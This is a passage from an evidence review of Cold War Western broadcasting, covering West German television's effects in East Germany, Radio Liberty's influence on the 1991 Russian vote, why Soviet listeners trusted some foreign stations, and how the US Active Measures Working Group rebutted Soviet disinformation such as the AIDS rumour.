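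They attribute this to escapism. East Germany had few restaurants, cinemas and clubs, and people watched Western programmes mainly for entertainment, which made life under the regime easier to bear. In the same survey, watching West German television raised satisfaction with leisure by 0.40 points on a five-point scale. There was weaker support for a rival explanation, that news of Western crime and unemployment put viewers off capitalism. Viewers felt about 0.17 points less attached to West Germany, but chance could explain that difference.

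Records of behaviour support the same conclusion. East Germans who applied to emigrate risked losing their jobs, so an application was a credible sign of discontent. In 1988 Dresden had 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents, the highest rate of the eight districts. Reception also varied within the Dresden district. From 1985 to 1988, counties there with no signal averaged 6.03 applications per 1,000 residents and counties with a full or partial signal averaged 2.82, though this comparison covers only 16 counties. Television was clearly not the only influence on emigration, since East Berlin, where everyone could watch Western television, had the second-highest rate, at 11.8.

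The study's main weakness is that its comparison depends largely on one district. If Dresden differed from the rest in some unrecorded way, that difference would look like an effect of television. Kern and Hainmueller reduced this risk by repeating the analysis on a 1984 survey and by replacing Dresden with Greifswald, a northern town that also had poor reception. Both checks again showed that television increased support for the regime, although only 167 people from Greifswald took part. The data also cover mainly young people, whose parents may have reacted differently.

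Unlike Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty, which were surrogate broadcasters, West German television made its programmes for West Germans. It reported on East German politics, but it also used films and light entertainment to compete for viewers. The East German result therefore does not show that the two radio stations strengthened communist governments. But it makes audience size a doubtful measure of political influence, especially because many Soviet radio listeners also tuned in for music and entertainment.

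### Protest in 1989

Even if Western television made East Germans more content on the whole, it might have helped those who were already angry organise. When mass protests began in the autumn of 1989, East German media first ignored them and then blamed them on a few "antisocial thugs", while West German television reported them every evening. *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, quotes the standard argument that television news of successful protests persuaded people elsewhere that they could protest too.

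Kern (2011), in *Foreign Media and Protest Diffusion in Authoritarian Regimes*, tested this argument with regional figures and surveys, using the same gaps in the television signal. If television spread the protests, places with a signal should have joined in more readily than places without one. He concluded that foreign television had not helped the protests to spread. Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern, in *How did West German TV affect East German protests*, also found no evidence that television played an important part in mobilising people. They think there is not yet enough evidence to establish whether mass media affect protest under authoritarian governments.

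Their caution is justified, because people in Dresden who could not watch the protests on television could probably still hear about them on the radio or from relatives. If so, the comparison tests whether television added anything to other sources of news, and is weak evidence on whether news from abroad mattered at all. Earlier events suggest that it sometimes did. In June 1953, RIAS, the American-run radio station in West Berlin, spread news of a strike by East Berlin workers to the rest of East Germany. According to the historian Christian Ostermann in the Hoover Institution's record, this accelerated the demonstrations, though East German intelligence concluded that the broadcasts had not incited the uprising. Ostermann worked from archives and had no region without radio to compare. It may also matter that West German television was familiar by 1989, whereas in 1953 people listened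 to RIAS openly as an act of defiance.

### Radio Liberty and the Russian vote of 1991

The closest evidence on the radios themselves concerns votes. In June 1991, Boris Yeltsin defeated several communist candidates in Russia's first presidential election. Garcia-Arenas, in *Essays on political economy*, a 2016 doctoral thesis at MIT, examined whether Radio Liberty had helped him.

Garcia-Arenas used NASA's measurements of the ionosphere, a layer of electrically charged gas high in the atmosphere, to estimate how easily people in each electoral district could receive Radio Liberty, and then compared the election results. Shortwave signals can cross a continent because they bounce off this layer. Radio Liberty's broadcasts from the Spanish coast, for example, reached Moscow after bouncing off it above Wrocław in Poland. The state of the ionosphere varies from place to place for physical reasons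 unrelated to politics, so some areas received the station better than others by chance.

Districts with better reception gave more votes to Yeltsin and fewer to the communists. The differences were statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but that does not show how many votes the station moved. In a study of a whole country's districts, even a fairly small shift could be significant. Garcia-Arenas also found support in survey data and ran placebo tests, which apply the same method to cases where the broadcasts should have had no effect.

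This design measures only who could hear the station, whereas the East German study also had data on who watched. A second weakness is that neighbouring districts have similar reception and may share other traits that affect how people vote. The placebo tests make it less likely that such traits explain the result, but cannot rule it out. Following the same places as reception changes gives stronger evidence, but a single election does not allow this. *War of the Waves*, a study of the BBC's broadcasts to Italy during the Second World War, did so using changes in sunspot activity, which alter the ionosphere. A town's reception therefore improved and worsened over time while most other things about the town stayed the same.

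The timing of the Russian vote also limits what we can infer from it about earlier decades. By then jamming had ended and opposition was legal. A listener who had lost faith in the Communist Party in 1975 could not vote for an opposition party.

### What the regimes feared and what witnesses remembered

Communist governments evidently believed that the broadcasts worked. The Soviet Union jammed Western stations for some forty years, made it a crime to spread their reports, and published perhaps thousands of articles against them. This is good evidence of what Soviet leaders feared, but their fears may have been mistaken.

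East Germany's government changed its mind about Western television. After the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, squads of young communists tore down hundreds of aerials that pointed west. By the 1980s, state-owned housing companies sometimes paid for shared aerials that gave tenants West German channels. When the authorities ordered Weissenberg to remove an illegal satellite dish, the town's mayor and local Party officials objected that residents had become "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to emigrate. In August 1988, such reports prompted the Politburo to allow almost all private satellite dishes. Kern and Hainmueller treat these archives as confirmation of their survey results. The files do show that officials came to see Western television as a calming influence. But the mayor wanted to keep the dish and had good reason to exaggerate its benefits, and the government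 may have found the ban too unpopular to enforce.

Soviet leaders also adapted by improving their own media. In 1965 the Party journal *Kommunist* warned that Western propagandists were using radio to spread "alien views". The government had already launched Mayak, a domestic station that combined frequent news with popular music, partly as an alternative to foreign stations. It added a magazine to rebut Western broadcasts in 1966 and a modern television news programme, *Vremya*, in 1968. Parta calls competition from Western radio one of several causes of these reforms, and says it often forced Soviet journalists to stay closer to the facts. If he is right, Western radio also affected people who never listened to it. Lisann estimated in 1975, from Soviet findings, that 20 to 30 per cent of the population doubted all Soviet sources of information, but he did not show how much of that doubt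 came from foreign radio rather than daily life.

Testimony from the region is more favorable to Western broadcasting than any of the statistics. Lyudmila Alexeyeva, a Soviet dissident, said that Western broadcasts "marked the beginning of the end" for the Soviet Party and its ideology. In 1989 the director of an institute in Kyiv wrote to Radio Liberty that Ukrainian intellectuals there credited Western radio with much of the change in the country. But dissidents were hardly neutral judges, because Western stations broadcast their banned writings and made their names known at home. Václav Havel, the Czech dissident who became president, greeted a former director of Radio Free Europe as a colleague. Letter writers were also among the stations' keenest listeners.

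Some testimony is more useful because it records what people did. During the attempted coup of August 1991, when state media withheld the news, Mikhail Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin relied on Radio Liberty to learn what was happening around the country as they resisted the plotters. Wolfgang Leonhard, a German communist trained in Moscow, returned to Berlin in 1945 to help establish the new order. By one account at the Stanford conference, RIAS destroyed his faith in Soviet communism, and he later defected to Yugoslavia. He is a rare example of a believer whose mind was changed by radio, though the story is second-hand.

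Some broadcasters were modest about their influence. Eugeniusz Smolar, who spoke about the BBC's Polish broadcasts at the same conference, warned against overstating the stations' success, particularly in the 1950s and 1960s, when many Poles had withdrawn from politics. J. F. Brown, a former director of Radio Free Europe, said that East Europeans were less interested in the station than it was in them.

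### How large were the effects, and when did they appear?

The most careful estimate of attitude change, from East Germany, shows a modest effect in the opposite direction to the one Western governments wanted. The one study of Radio Liberty that avoids the selection problem finds an effect in the direction they hoped for. It is good evidence that the station changed some votes, but weaker evidence that it decided any outcome. The airliner survey suggests a much larger effect on belief about a single event. Perhaps a third of the gap between listeners and non-listeners was due to listening, with a wide margin of error.

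None of these figures measures the effect of forty years of broadcasting on a whole society. A study of signal coverage compares places that could receive a broadcast with places that could not. If listeners passed the news on, or if foreign competition improved Soviet television everywhere, then people without a signal were affected too, and the comparison understates the total effect. The long-run influence of Western radio may have been larger than these studies could detect, but the evidence for that is testimony and historical judgement.

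The evidence is clearer about when Western broadcasts had influence. They influenced belief most when official media were hiding a specific fact and the audience did not feel threatened by the West. They visibly influenced behaviour when listeners could act on what they heard, as in the 1991 election and the coup two months later. When people tuned in mainly for entertainment, the broadcasts could reach almost everyone and still leave the government more secure.

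## Why did listeners trust some foreign stations?

Soviet listeners trusted the BBC more than any other Western station. In 1985 and 1987 Radio Liberty's research unit asked Soviet travellers to rate the stations they heard. Parta reports the answers as net scores, the percentage of favourable answers minus the percentage of unfavourable ones.

| Station | Credibility, 1985 | Credibility, 1987 | Friendly tone, 1985 | Friendly tone, 1987 | Relevance, 1985 | Relevance, 1987 |
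|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | 47 | 56 | 7 | 21 | 44 | 44 |
| Deutsche Welle | 26 | 45 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 33 |
| Radio Liberty | 24 | 38 | −12 | 7 | 45 | 54 |
| VOA | 19 | 33 | 1 | 15 | 51 | 50 |

Every station had a positive credibility score in both years, so more listeners believed each one than disbelieved it. Listeners called the two American-funded stations tendentious more often than they did the BBC or Deutsche Welle, and this lowered the American stations' scores.

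In the Hoover Institution record, Johnson and Parta give nine reasons for the success of Western radio, mainly Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty. One of them, the supply of books and leaflets, has more to do with reach than with trust. The rest can be grouped into five conditions: the stations reported bad news about their own side, kept some distance from the governments that funded them, knew the countries they addressed and put people from those countries on air, spoke calmly (after some early mistakes), and had an audience that wanted the service. Because Johnson and Parta set out to explain a success, their list cannot show which conditions mattered most. Comparing the stations with one another, and with their own earlier broadcasts, helps a little.

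### Bad news and the other side's arguments

Elena Bashkirova, the sociologist who presented the Soviet Academy's survey in 2004, thought the Vietnam War and Watergate, the scandal that brought down President Nixon, were the decisive subjects in convincing Soviet listeners that Radio Liberty was reliable. Her judgement carries weight because she had worked for a Soviet institute, but the conference record cites no survey question that tested it.

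A station that reports only its enemy's failures gives listeners no way to tell news from advocacy. When an American-funded station reported American failures at length, listeners could see that its editors would report accurately even when it embarrassed their sponsor. The BBC had taken the same approach in the Second World War. *Radio Power* (Hale, 1975) describes its policy of telling the truth in good times and bad, at the risk of seeming insipid, to build a long-term reputation.

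In April 1945 the American army researchers Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield tested a related idea by playing soldiers one of two programmes arguing that the war against Japan would be long. One gave only the arguments for a long war, while the other also gave some of the arguments against. The researchers had already asked the men how long they expected the war to last. Schramm (1960), in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*, reprinted the results for men who had expected less than two years and so disagreed with the programmes.

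| Men who had expected a short war | One-sided programme | Two-sided programme |
|---|---|---|
| **Not counting on much Soviet help** | | |
| Moved to a longer estimate | 36% | 52% |
| Said the programme gave the facts well | 56% | 61% |
| **Counting on a great deal of Soviet help** | | |
| Moved to a longer estimate | 36% | 43% |
| Said the programme gave the facts well | 53% | 37% |

The two-sided programme changed more minds, especially among men who were not counting on Soviet help. There were only about 80 men in each of the two groups compared, so the 16-point gap is close to the largest that chance would be likely to produce.

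The researchers could take no position on whether the Soviet Union might join the war, so neither programme mentioned the possibility. Moscow had announced less than a week earlier that it would not renew its non-aggression pact with Japan, which made the omission conspicuous. Men who were counting on Soviet help rated the facts in the two-sided programme much lower than those in the one-sided programme. The experimenters concluded that omitting an argument the audience knows damages the authority of a programme that appears to cover everything more than that of one that openly argues for one side.

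Two-sided messages were more effective with better-educated men and with men who initially disagreed, while one-sided messages worked better on men who already agreed, particularly the less educated. In a summary that the Social Science Research Council published in 1949, the army researchers saw signs that hearing both sides slightly weakened the support of the less able men who already agreed. If the same pattern held for Western radio, candour should have helped most with educated listeners who still accepted much of the Soviet view, and least with the convinced critics who made up half of Radio Liberty's audience.

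### Distance from the sponsor

VOA's charter promised comprehensive news, which exposed the station to the danger the army researchers had found. The charter began as an executive order in 1960 and became law in 1976, and officials kept interfering with VOA's coverage in between. Early in the Vietnam War, VOA broadcast an analysis critical of the Soviet Union while the Soviet premier was visiting Hanoi. The Johnson administration then pressed the station to clear its news analyses with the director of USIA, and editors cut criticism of the administration from VOA's summaries of the American press. The Nixon administration, which wanted better relations with Moscow, stopped VOA from broadcasting extracts from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago*. In 1981, by contrast, a political appointee at USIA wanted VOA to call the Soviet Union the "last great predatory empire on Earth", but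 soon resigned.

VOA's language services had to carry an official editorial, usually once a day, which staff in Washington wrote in English for translation. The rest of their output was essentially independent journalism, according to the Cold War Radio Museum, a website on the stations' history. Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty did not have to argue for particular American policies, and after 1972 a separate board stood between them and the State Department.

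The editorials seem to have done little damage to VOA's credibility. VOA had the lowest credibility score in both years, but it trailed Radio Liberty, which carried no such editorials, by only five points each time. In 1985, 13 per cent of listeners to Western radio said they tuned in partly to hear the official viewpoint. Labelled editorials gave these listeners that viewpoint, and other listeners could discount them.

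Silence probably did more harm. According to the museum, the State Department, USIA and cautious VOA managers restricted discussion of the Katyn massacre, in which the Soviet secret police killed thousands of Polish prisoners in 1940. Few subjects mattered more to Poles. In the 1970s Radio Free Europe had about five times VOA's Polish audience, though some of that gap must come from its much fuller schedule of programmes about Poland.

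The BBC also depended on public money, but it avoided appearing to follow any government's line, including Britain's. Eugeniusz Smolar, who ran its Polish service, recalled conflicts with the British authorities that nearly led to the BBC's dissolution. Listeners could hear the results of those conflicts in the news bulletins, even though they could not have known the details.

### Local knowledge and tone

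Radio Free Europe's knowledge of daily life in the bloc impressed its audience. Polish listeners sometimes asked how editors in Munich could know the weather forecast for Warsaw. According to Johnson, the editors got it from the station's monitors, who listened to Radio Warsaw at five in the morning. By 1957 the monitors were regularly following 35 Soviet-bloc stations and transcribing up to 50,000 words a day. In December 1970 they picked up the first signs of unrest on the Polish coast from Radio Gdansk, and within 30 minutes the Polish Service was reporting it to the whole country.

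In the 1950s and 1960s, Radio Free Europe staffed its Bulgarian Service with émigrés who had lost touch with the country. The historian Jordan Baev says their bombast appealed mainly to people who were already strongly anti-communist, and that the BBC, Voice of America and French radio were more effective. From the mid-1970s new exiles joined, including the writer Georgi Markov. They were well known in Bulgaria and knew the secrets of the communist elite, and the station began to have some success. Bulgarians were also growing disillusioned with the regime in those years, which may explain part of the improvement.

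Radio Liberty changed its tone much earlier. An émigré coalition influenced its first broadcasts in 1953, and many of the broadcasters vented their hatred of the regime on air. One deliberately sneered whenever he said Khrushchev's name. Boris Shub, who had been a political adviser at RIAS in Berlin, argued that this repelled the people the station most needed to reach. He thought the average Soviet listener was proud of the victory over Nazi Germany, still believed in Lenin's ideals and distrusted émigrés. Under his guidance, the station dropped the invective and talked frankly about the hardships of Soviet life. Sosin, a former director of programme planning at Radio Liberty, adds that experts on Soviet politics continued to advise the station on tone for years.

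Shub was probably right, but nobody can show it from audience data. The station could question very few Soviet listeners in the 1950s, so nobody can compare their trust before and after the change.

The later ratings suggest that a friendly tone was neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. In 1985 listeners found Radio Liberty more critical than friendly, yet more of them believed it than disbelieved it. In 1987 the BBC was rated the friendliest and most credible station, while VOA was the second-friendliest and the least credible.

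The BBC also took the opposite approach to local voices. It moved correspondents every few years so that they would not "go native", seldom discussed the censored local press and kept emotion out of its reports. It led on credibility but trailed both American-funded stations on relevance. Smolar thought Radio Free Europe was always "on the warpath", while the BBC's detachment made it trustworthy but, as the conference record puts it, an "ineffective agent of change". Local voices seem to have made a station matter to listeners more than they made it believable.

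### What distrust does to a message

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports the best-known experiment on trust from this period. Students in a Yale history course gave their opinions on four current issues and rated a long list of sources. Five days later, a guest lecturer gave them booklets containing one article on each issue.

The researchers varied the name at the end of each article. Some students read an article on whether engineers could yet build an atomic submarine, attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 per cent of the class trusted. Others read the same article attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, which 1 per cent trusted. The students answered questions immediately afterwards and again four weeks later. Only 61 attended all three sessions, but each read four articles, which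 gave 244 cases.

| | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Net share who moved towards the article's view, straight afterwards | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| The same, four weeks later | 12.3% | 14.0% |
| Facts recalled out of four, straight afterwards | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Facts recalled out of four, four weeks later | 2.58 | 2.67 |

Students learned as many facts from sources they distrusted as from sources they trusted. At first, distrust only kept them from accepting a source's conclusion. Smolar described a similar attitude among Poles in the 1960s, who reasoned that the truth lay somewhere between Radio Free Europe and state propaganda. Such listeners could still learn facts from a station they distrusted.

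The effect varied by subject. A net 36 per cent of readers shifted towards an article's view on the atomic submarine when it was attributed to Oppenheimer, compared with a net zero when it was attributed to *Pravda*. On the future of cinemas, slightly more readers shifted when the article was attributed to a gossip columnist than when it was attributed to *Fortune* magazine.

After four weeks, the trusted sources had lost their advantage. Hovland and Weiss explained this partly by a "sleeper effect", in which people stop connecting a message with its distrusted source and so come to accept it. This explanation is doubtful. In *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?* (1974), Gillig and Greenwald ran seven replications with 656 people in total and never found a delayed rise in persuasion, though messages from credible sources did become less persuasive over time. Pratkanis, Greenwald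 and colleagues distinguish a true sleeper effect from a "relative" one, in which the trusted message loses its effect faster than the distrusted one.

Hovland and Weiss warned that their results applied to a captive audience. Their students had to read *Pravda*'s article, whereas a Soviet citizen who distrusted Radio Liberty could listen to something else and so learn nothing from the station. Hovland and Weiss also expected no sleeper effect when a source is so closely tied to a position that thinking of one brings the other to mind, as was probably true of Radio Liberty and its opposition to the Soviet regime. The fading still matters for broadcasters, because if the benefit of a good reputation wears off within a month, a station has to earn it again with each broadcast, and one well-received report achieves little.

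### The CIA's secret funding

That experiment implies that listeners should have discounted what they heard once they learned that a hostile intelligence service was paying for their favourite station. Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty became an unintended test of this when press reports and disclosures in Congress between 1967 and 1971 exposed the CIA funding they had hidden.

Parta recalls that the exposure put both stations at risk of closure in the early 1970s, until a commission investigated and Congress let them continue with a new independent status.

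It is hard to find evidence that the disclosures damaged listeners' trust, but the evidence is indirect. Nobody measured trust before and after, and Parta's credibility scores start only in 1985. Radio Free Europe's Polish audience reached its recorded peak during the unrest of December 1970, amid the disclosures, and stayed large through the decade, according to both the station's surveys and the regime's polls. Poles also continued to prefer it to VOA, whose American sponsorship had never been secret. In 1985, Radio Liberty's credibility was slightly higher than VOA's.

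Listeners probably learned little from the disclosure, because Communist officials had long described the broadcasters as paid agents of Western governments. Jane Curry interviewed forty high-level Polish officials and found that the elite had, at various times, treated Radio Free Europe as a guide to official American positions. American money was also less of a disgrace in Eastern Europe than in party propaganda, since Johnson and Parta describe Eastern Europeans as mostly pro-American. They give that as a reason for the stations' success, but it may also explain why the disclosure did so little harm.

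Another reason is that much of what the stations broadcast could be checked, even though they hid who funded them. Peter Zvagulis, a former director of the Latvian service, cited a KGB official who conceded that 99 per cent of the programming was truthful. Johnson and other veterans insist that the CIA left editorial decisions to the stations' staff in Munich. Westlake (2018) stresses that Radio Liberty was nonetheless an integral part of American foreign policy and aimed to undermine the legitimacy of communist rule. Both descriptions can be true, since the editors worked within broad guidance from Washington.

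The audience figures would not reveal a loss of trust among people who kept listening because they had nothing better to listen to. They also do not show how being caught broadcasting falsehoods would have affected a station.

### How much did Soviet media help?

Most of this account comes from people who worked for the stations, including Johnson, Parta, Smolar and Sosin, and Shub's reform is known mainly through colleagues. Risso warns that histories by practitioners tend to overrate particular programmes, and that how successful a programme seemed to its makers may have little to do with how successful it was.

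Soviet evidence is less favourable to the stations. In the Soviet Academy's survey of six cities, opinion was almost evenly split, with 37 per cent trusting Western radio fully or partly, 32 per cent not trusting it and 31 per cent giving no opinion. Parta calls these figures impressive, because they include people who never listened, and some respondents may have hidden their trust from a Soviet interviewer. Soviet researchers were also surprised that trust was so high. Only 7 per cent said they listened for trustworthy information, while 33 per cent wanted information that differed from the official view. Many people seem to have valued the stations for offering a different view, and then decided for themselves what to believe.

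Soviet censorship made it easy for foreign stations to offer something different. Mark Pomar, who worked for both VOA and RFE/RL, writes that the Soviet Union "ceded the ground" to foreign stations by controlling all public discussion. His article for the Washington think tank CEPA, *Golden Age of Cold War Radio Offers Lessons Today in Russia*, also credits "a friendly and open audience". KGB files support his account. When Khrushchev denounced Stalin in a closed speech in 1956, the Soviet media did not discuss it, and KGB interrogations recorded deep anger among people who had to learn of it from foreign radio. Amir Weiner, who studied the files, cautions that they come from police investigations and are no substitute for opinion polls.

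The same pattern appeared thirty years later, after Chernobyl. In a survey of Soviet citizens, 36 per cent had first heard of the disaster from Western radio and 28 per cent from Soviet television. Czechoslovak state media took three days to report the accident and never gave health advice. Nearly half of the people polled there had taken precautions on the advice of Western stations, such as cutting down on milk and vegetables. Acting on a broadcast is a better sign of trust than a survey answer, but people may follow the only advice they get without thinking highly of its source.

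Trust in foreign stations does not seem to have depended entirely on distrust of domestic media. Soviet newspapers became much franker between 1985 and 1987, yet the credibility of all four stations rose by between 9 and 19 points. Parta suggests that the newly open press was confirming what the stations had said for years. The comparison is imperfect, because the stations were softening their tone at the same time, and the end of jamming on VOA and the BBC in 1987 changed who was listening. Franker domestic news did reduce the stations' audience, though apparently not the trust of those who kept listening. Soviet listening slumped in 1986, which fits Curry's finding that Radio Free Europe's influence in Poland waned whenever the Polish media had more freedom to report and criticise.

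## How did governments rebut Soviet disinformation, and did it work?

Western radio had the most influence when Soviet media were hiding a fact. Rebuttal is harder, because the audience has already heard a false story and may have reasons to like it. In the United States, rebuttal was the job of the Active Measures Working Group, which began meeting around the summer of 1981.

Dennis Kux, a career diplomat in the State Department's intelligence bureau, chaired the group. The CIA's specialists apparently wanted the State Department to lead because readers would trust its publications more than the CIA's. The group's first members came from the State Department, the Defense Department, the CIA, the FBI and USIA, and officials from military intelligence, the arms control agency and the National Security Council staff soon joined. Fewer than 20 people took part. They had other jobs, met at most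 once a week and had no budget. Schoen and Lamb, who wrote the main history of the group, interviewed many of its members and wanted the government to revive this kind of work, so their praise should be discounted somewhat.

### From first report to publication

Until then, most State Department officials had preferred to ignore forgeries, thinking that a reply would only dignify them. Kux's group told USIA's offices abroad to report every forgery and planted story they found. Analysts at the State Department and the CIA then examined each one. The CIA had a computer database of past forgeries and access to defectors, including Stanislav Levchenko, who had run active measures for the KGB in Tokyo.

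The analysts first examined a suspect document's workmanship, because Soviet forgers were skilled and Libyan forgers and cranks were not. They then looked for slips, such as an outdated cable-numbering system or a place name transliterated by a Russian speaker. They also asked whom the document harmed and whether it matched a current Soviet campaign. In July 1983, forged cables, supposedly from the American embassy in Rome, blamed the United States for the shooting of Pope John Paul II. The forgeries were excellent, but an odd spelling of "Brasilia" suggested that the text had been translated from Russian, and the group exposed them in September.

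The group's first public report, in October 1981, was four pages long, and the State Department sent out 14,000 copies. Short papers called Foreign Affairs Notes followed. From 1983, members also travelled abroad, usually briefing a country's intelligence service in the morning and its journalists later in the day.

Good intelligence made rebuttal faster. In the first week of July 1984, the KGB's Washington station posted letters in the name of the Ku Klux Klan to the Olympic committees of 20 African and Asian countries, threatening to kill their athletes at the Los Angeles Games. *What's Old Is New Again*, a 2022 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes the American response. Eleven days before the Games opened, the CIA explained to senior officials why it thought the letters were Soviet. The grammar suggested a Slavic-language speaker, the letters hyphenated "Ku-Klux",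 which the Klan did not, and Soviet media had picked up the story suspiciously fast. An FBI source inside the KGB confirmed that the letters were Soviet, and the FBI then had to decide how much it could publish without getting the source killed. The Attorney General denounced the letters in August, as the Games were ending. No African country withdrew, but the public denunciation came too late to be the reason. Private reassurance from American diplomats may have helped.

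### Why the group left argument alone

Kux wanted enough evidence to "get a grand jury indictment", meaning probable cause, before the group accused Moscow of anything. He learned the need for this early on, when an official from the Soviet news agency TASS corrected the group's facts at a press conference. When a tape of a fake conversation between Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher appeared in 1983, the group said it was a fake but did not blame Moscow, because it could not be sure. The following January the British punk band Crass admitted making it. Kathleen Bailey, who led the group from 1986, recalled that members often knew a story was Moscow's work but kept quiet because they could not prove it.

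Kux had also seen Reagan's more ideological appointees mistake ordinary Soviet propaganda, and even Soviet foreign policy positions, for deception. Analysts can show that a letter is forged, but they cannot show in the same way that new American missiles would make Europe safer. Many opponents of the missiles had reached their view without Soviet help.

An episode in 1982 showed the danger of blurring the two. Reagan said that foreign interests were manipulating the American nuclear freeze movement. When journalists asked for evidence, the White House cited the group's publications, including a paper on the World Peace Council, a Soviet front organisation. The House intelligence committee then released its own report, and Edward Boland, the congressman who presented it, said that Soviet agents had had "no significant influence" on the movement. The group's paper may well have been accurate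 about the front organisation, but the White House used it to discredit an opinion that many Americans held.

The group also had a practical reason to keep to a short list of cases that it could prove from unclassified material. This caused less alarm among regional specialists at the State Department, who feared that the group would upset foreign governments, and at the CIA and FBI, which feared for their sources. Herbert Romerstein, USIA's specialist on Soviet disinformation, wanted unrestricted political warfare as long as the messages were true. A separate, classified group at the National Security Council took on more aggressive work from the end of 1983, which eased the pressure on Kux's group.

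The narrow rule also made it harder for critics to reply that both sides lied. They had grounds to say so, because British officials had forged documents and the CIA had planted dubious stories in Afghan newspapers under a Soviet military seal.

The group did not always keep to its rule. Some papers simply embarrassed Moscow, such as one on Soviet trawlers depleting West African fish stocks. And proof was not always enough. When the group traced a forged transcript about American tank sales to the Israeli government, its superiors told it, in Kux's words, to "go away and shut up".

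### The AIDS rumour, 1983 to 1992

On 17 July 1983 the *Patriot*, an Indian newspaper that often printed material from the KGB, ran a front-page letter from an unnamed "well-known American scientist and anthropologist" claiming that the Pentagon had created AIDS in weapons experiments and might soon move the work to Pakistan. Bailey's newspaper article *Soviets Sponsor Spread of AIDS Disinformation* (1987) explains that an Indian paper was chosen because Western journalists insisted on a source, and Soviet media could now cite the *Patriot*. But AIDS was not yet a serious problem in India, and the story lay dormant. The next attempt came two years later, according to East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023).

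The KGB built on an existing accusation. Douglas Selvage, a historian who has studied the East German files, says in the MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver”* (2020) that in 1983 some gay Americans were already accusing their government of making the AIDS virus. The KGB added the claim that it was made at Fort Detrick, an army laboratory in Maryland. Many Black Americans found such stories plausible because the US Public Health Service had left Black men with syphilis untreated until 1972 in order to study the disease.

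The first archival proof of a KGB campaign is a telegram to Bulgarian intelligence dated 7 September 1985, which Selvage and Christopher Nehring published in the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*. The KGB wrote that it wanted people abroad to believe AIDS came from a Pentagon weapons experiment. In October the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* repeated the story and cited the *Patriot*. The American ambassador, Arthur Hartman, asked the paper to print his letter of protest, but it did not. American officials assumed the protest, and the absurdity of the charge, would keep the story from spreading.

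For a while they seemed to be right. The story reached Nicaragua in November, according to the history website Bunk, but most of the papers that printed it were small or pro-communist. Soviet media ran it at least five more times in the spring of 1986. Then Jakob Segal, a retired biologist in East Berlin, and his wife Lilli, also a scientist, wrote a 52-page paper arguing that the US military had built the virus from two others. The paper circulated as a brochure at a summit of non-aligned countries in Harare in August and September 1986, and the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, later claimed to have helped with the copying. Many African readers welcomed it because they felt accused by the rival theory that the virus came from Africa. By the end of the year, newspapers in Kampala, Nairobi, Lagos and Dakar had carried the rumour.

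On 10 October 1986, American diplomats in Berlin met Lilli Segal to explain the errors in the paper. She repeated her claims, and TASS ran the story again the same day. On 26 October the *Sunday Express*, a conservative British tabloid, put the story on its front page, and a wire service sent it round the world within hours. Major newspapers in over 30 countries had carried it within weeks, and in over 50 by April 1987. During 1987 the rumour appeared in over 80 countries and 30 languages.

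Scientists responded faster than officials did. Soviet media had quoted John Seale, a London doctor who said that the AIDS virus was a weapon. On the day of the *Sunday Express* story, by Bailey's dating, the *Guardian*'s medical correspondent reported that a leading British virologist had dismissed Seale's claims. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet Union's senior AIDS specialist, had also dismissed them. His view was particularly useful because it contradicted his own country's propaganda, and Bailey quoted Soviet experts when she toured Africa that November.

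| Claim | Answer | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| *Patriot* letter, 17 July 1983 | Hartman's unpublished protest, no earlier than October 1985 | Over 2 years |
| The Segals' brochure in Harare, August–September 1986 | American diplomats meet Lilli Segal, 10 October 1986 | About a month |
| *Sunday Express*, 26 October 1986 | Bailey's newspaper article, 19 April 1987 | Nearly 6 months |
| *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, October 1985 | The group's paper on the AIDS campaign, July 1987 | 21 months |

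The delay after October 1985 was due partly to caution and partly to a vacancy. The group's chairman had retired that autumn, and the State Department went months without naming a permanent replacement while officials argued over appointments. The group therefore had no permanent leader when the campaign restarted.

Pressure on Moscow grew in 1987. The group discussed the rumour again in the US State Department's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987), a report to Congress dated August and released in October. The Reagan administration also threatened to end joint AIDS research unless the stories stopped. On 23 October, the date on the Soviet *Minutes of a Conversation between M.S. Gorbachev* and George Shultz, Gorbachev brought out a heavily underlined copy of the report and complained that it encouraged hatred of his country. According to a press article of the time, *K.G.B. Runs Commerce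 Unit, U.S. Says*, Shultz refused to apologise, although he had not yet seen the report.

On 30 October the Soviet Union promised to disavow the charge, and in November Soviet scientists did so in the official media. Gorbachev also told Charles Wick, the director of USIA, that there would be "no more disinformation". *What's Old Is New Again* places this remark at the Washington summit in December, while Schoen and Lamb put it only days after the quarrel with Shultz. In 1992, nine years after the *Patriot* letter, Yevgeny Primakov, the head of Russia's new foreign intelligence service, admitted that the KGB had been behind the story.

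### What the answers did to the press and the public

Stopping a government from spreading a lie and persuading people who have already heard it that it is false require separate evidence. Rebuttals should also be judged by their effect on press coverage, where the record is poor. The rumour kept spreading to more countries while diplomats and scientists were answering it. In 1987 Dan Rather reported the Soviet accusation on the CBS evening news without asking the American government for a reply.

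Some editors became more careful. The Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* investigated the charge of a Soviet disinformation campaign and found it justified. An Austrian publication that received a forged document checked with the American embassy and then ran a story about the forgery. But the group or its admirers collected these success stories, and nobody counted the editors who turned the AIDS story down.

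Schoen and Lamb concede that there are no systematic studies of foreign opinion before and after the group's work. The best direct evidence is a conversation in Africa in November 1986, when a government official told Bailey he believed the United States had made the virus because so many newspapers said so. He changed his mind only after she explained where the story came from and showed him what leading scientists had said. This suggests that the method could work on one attentive person at a time.

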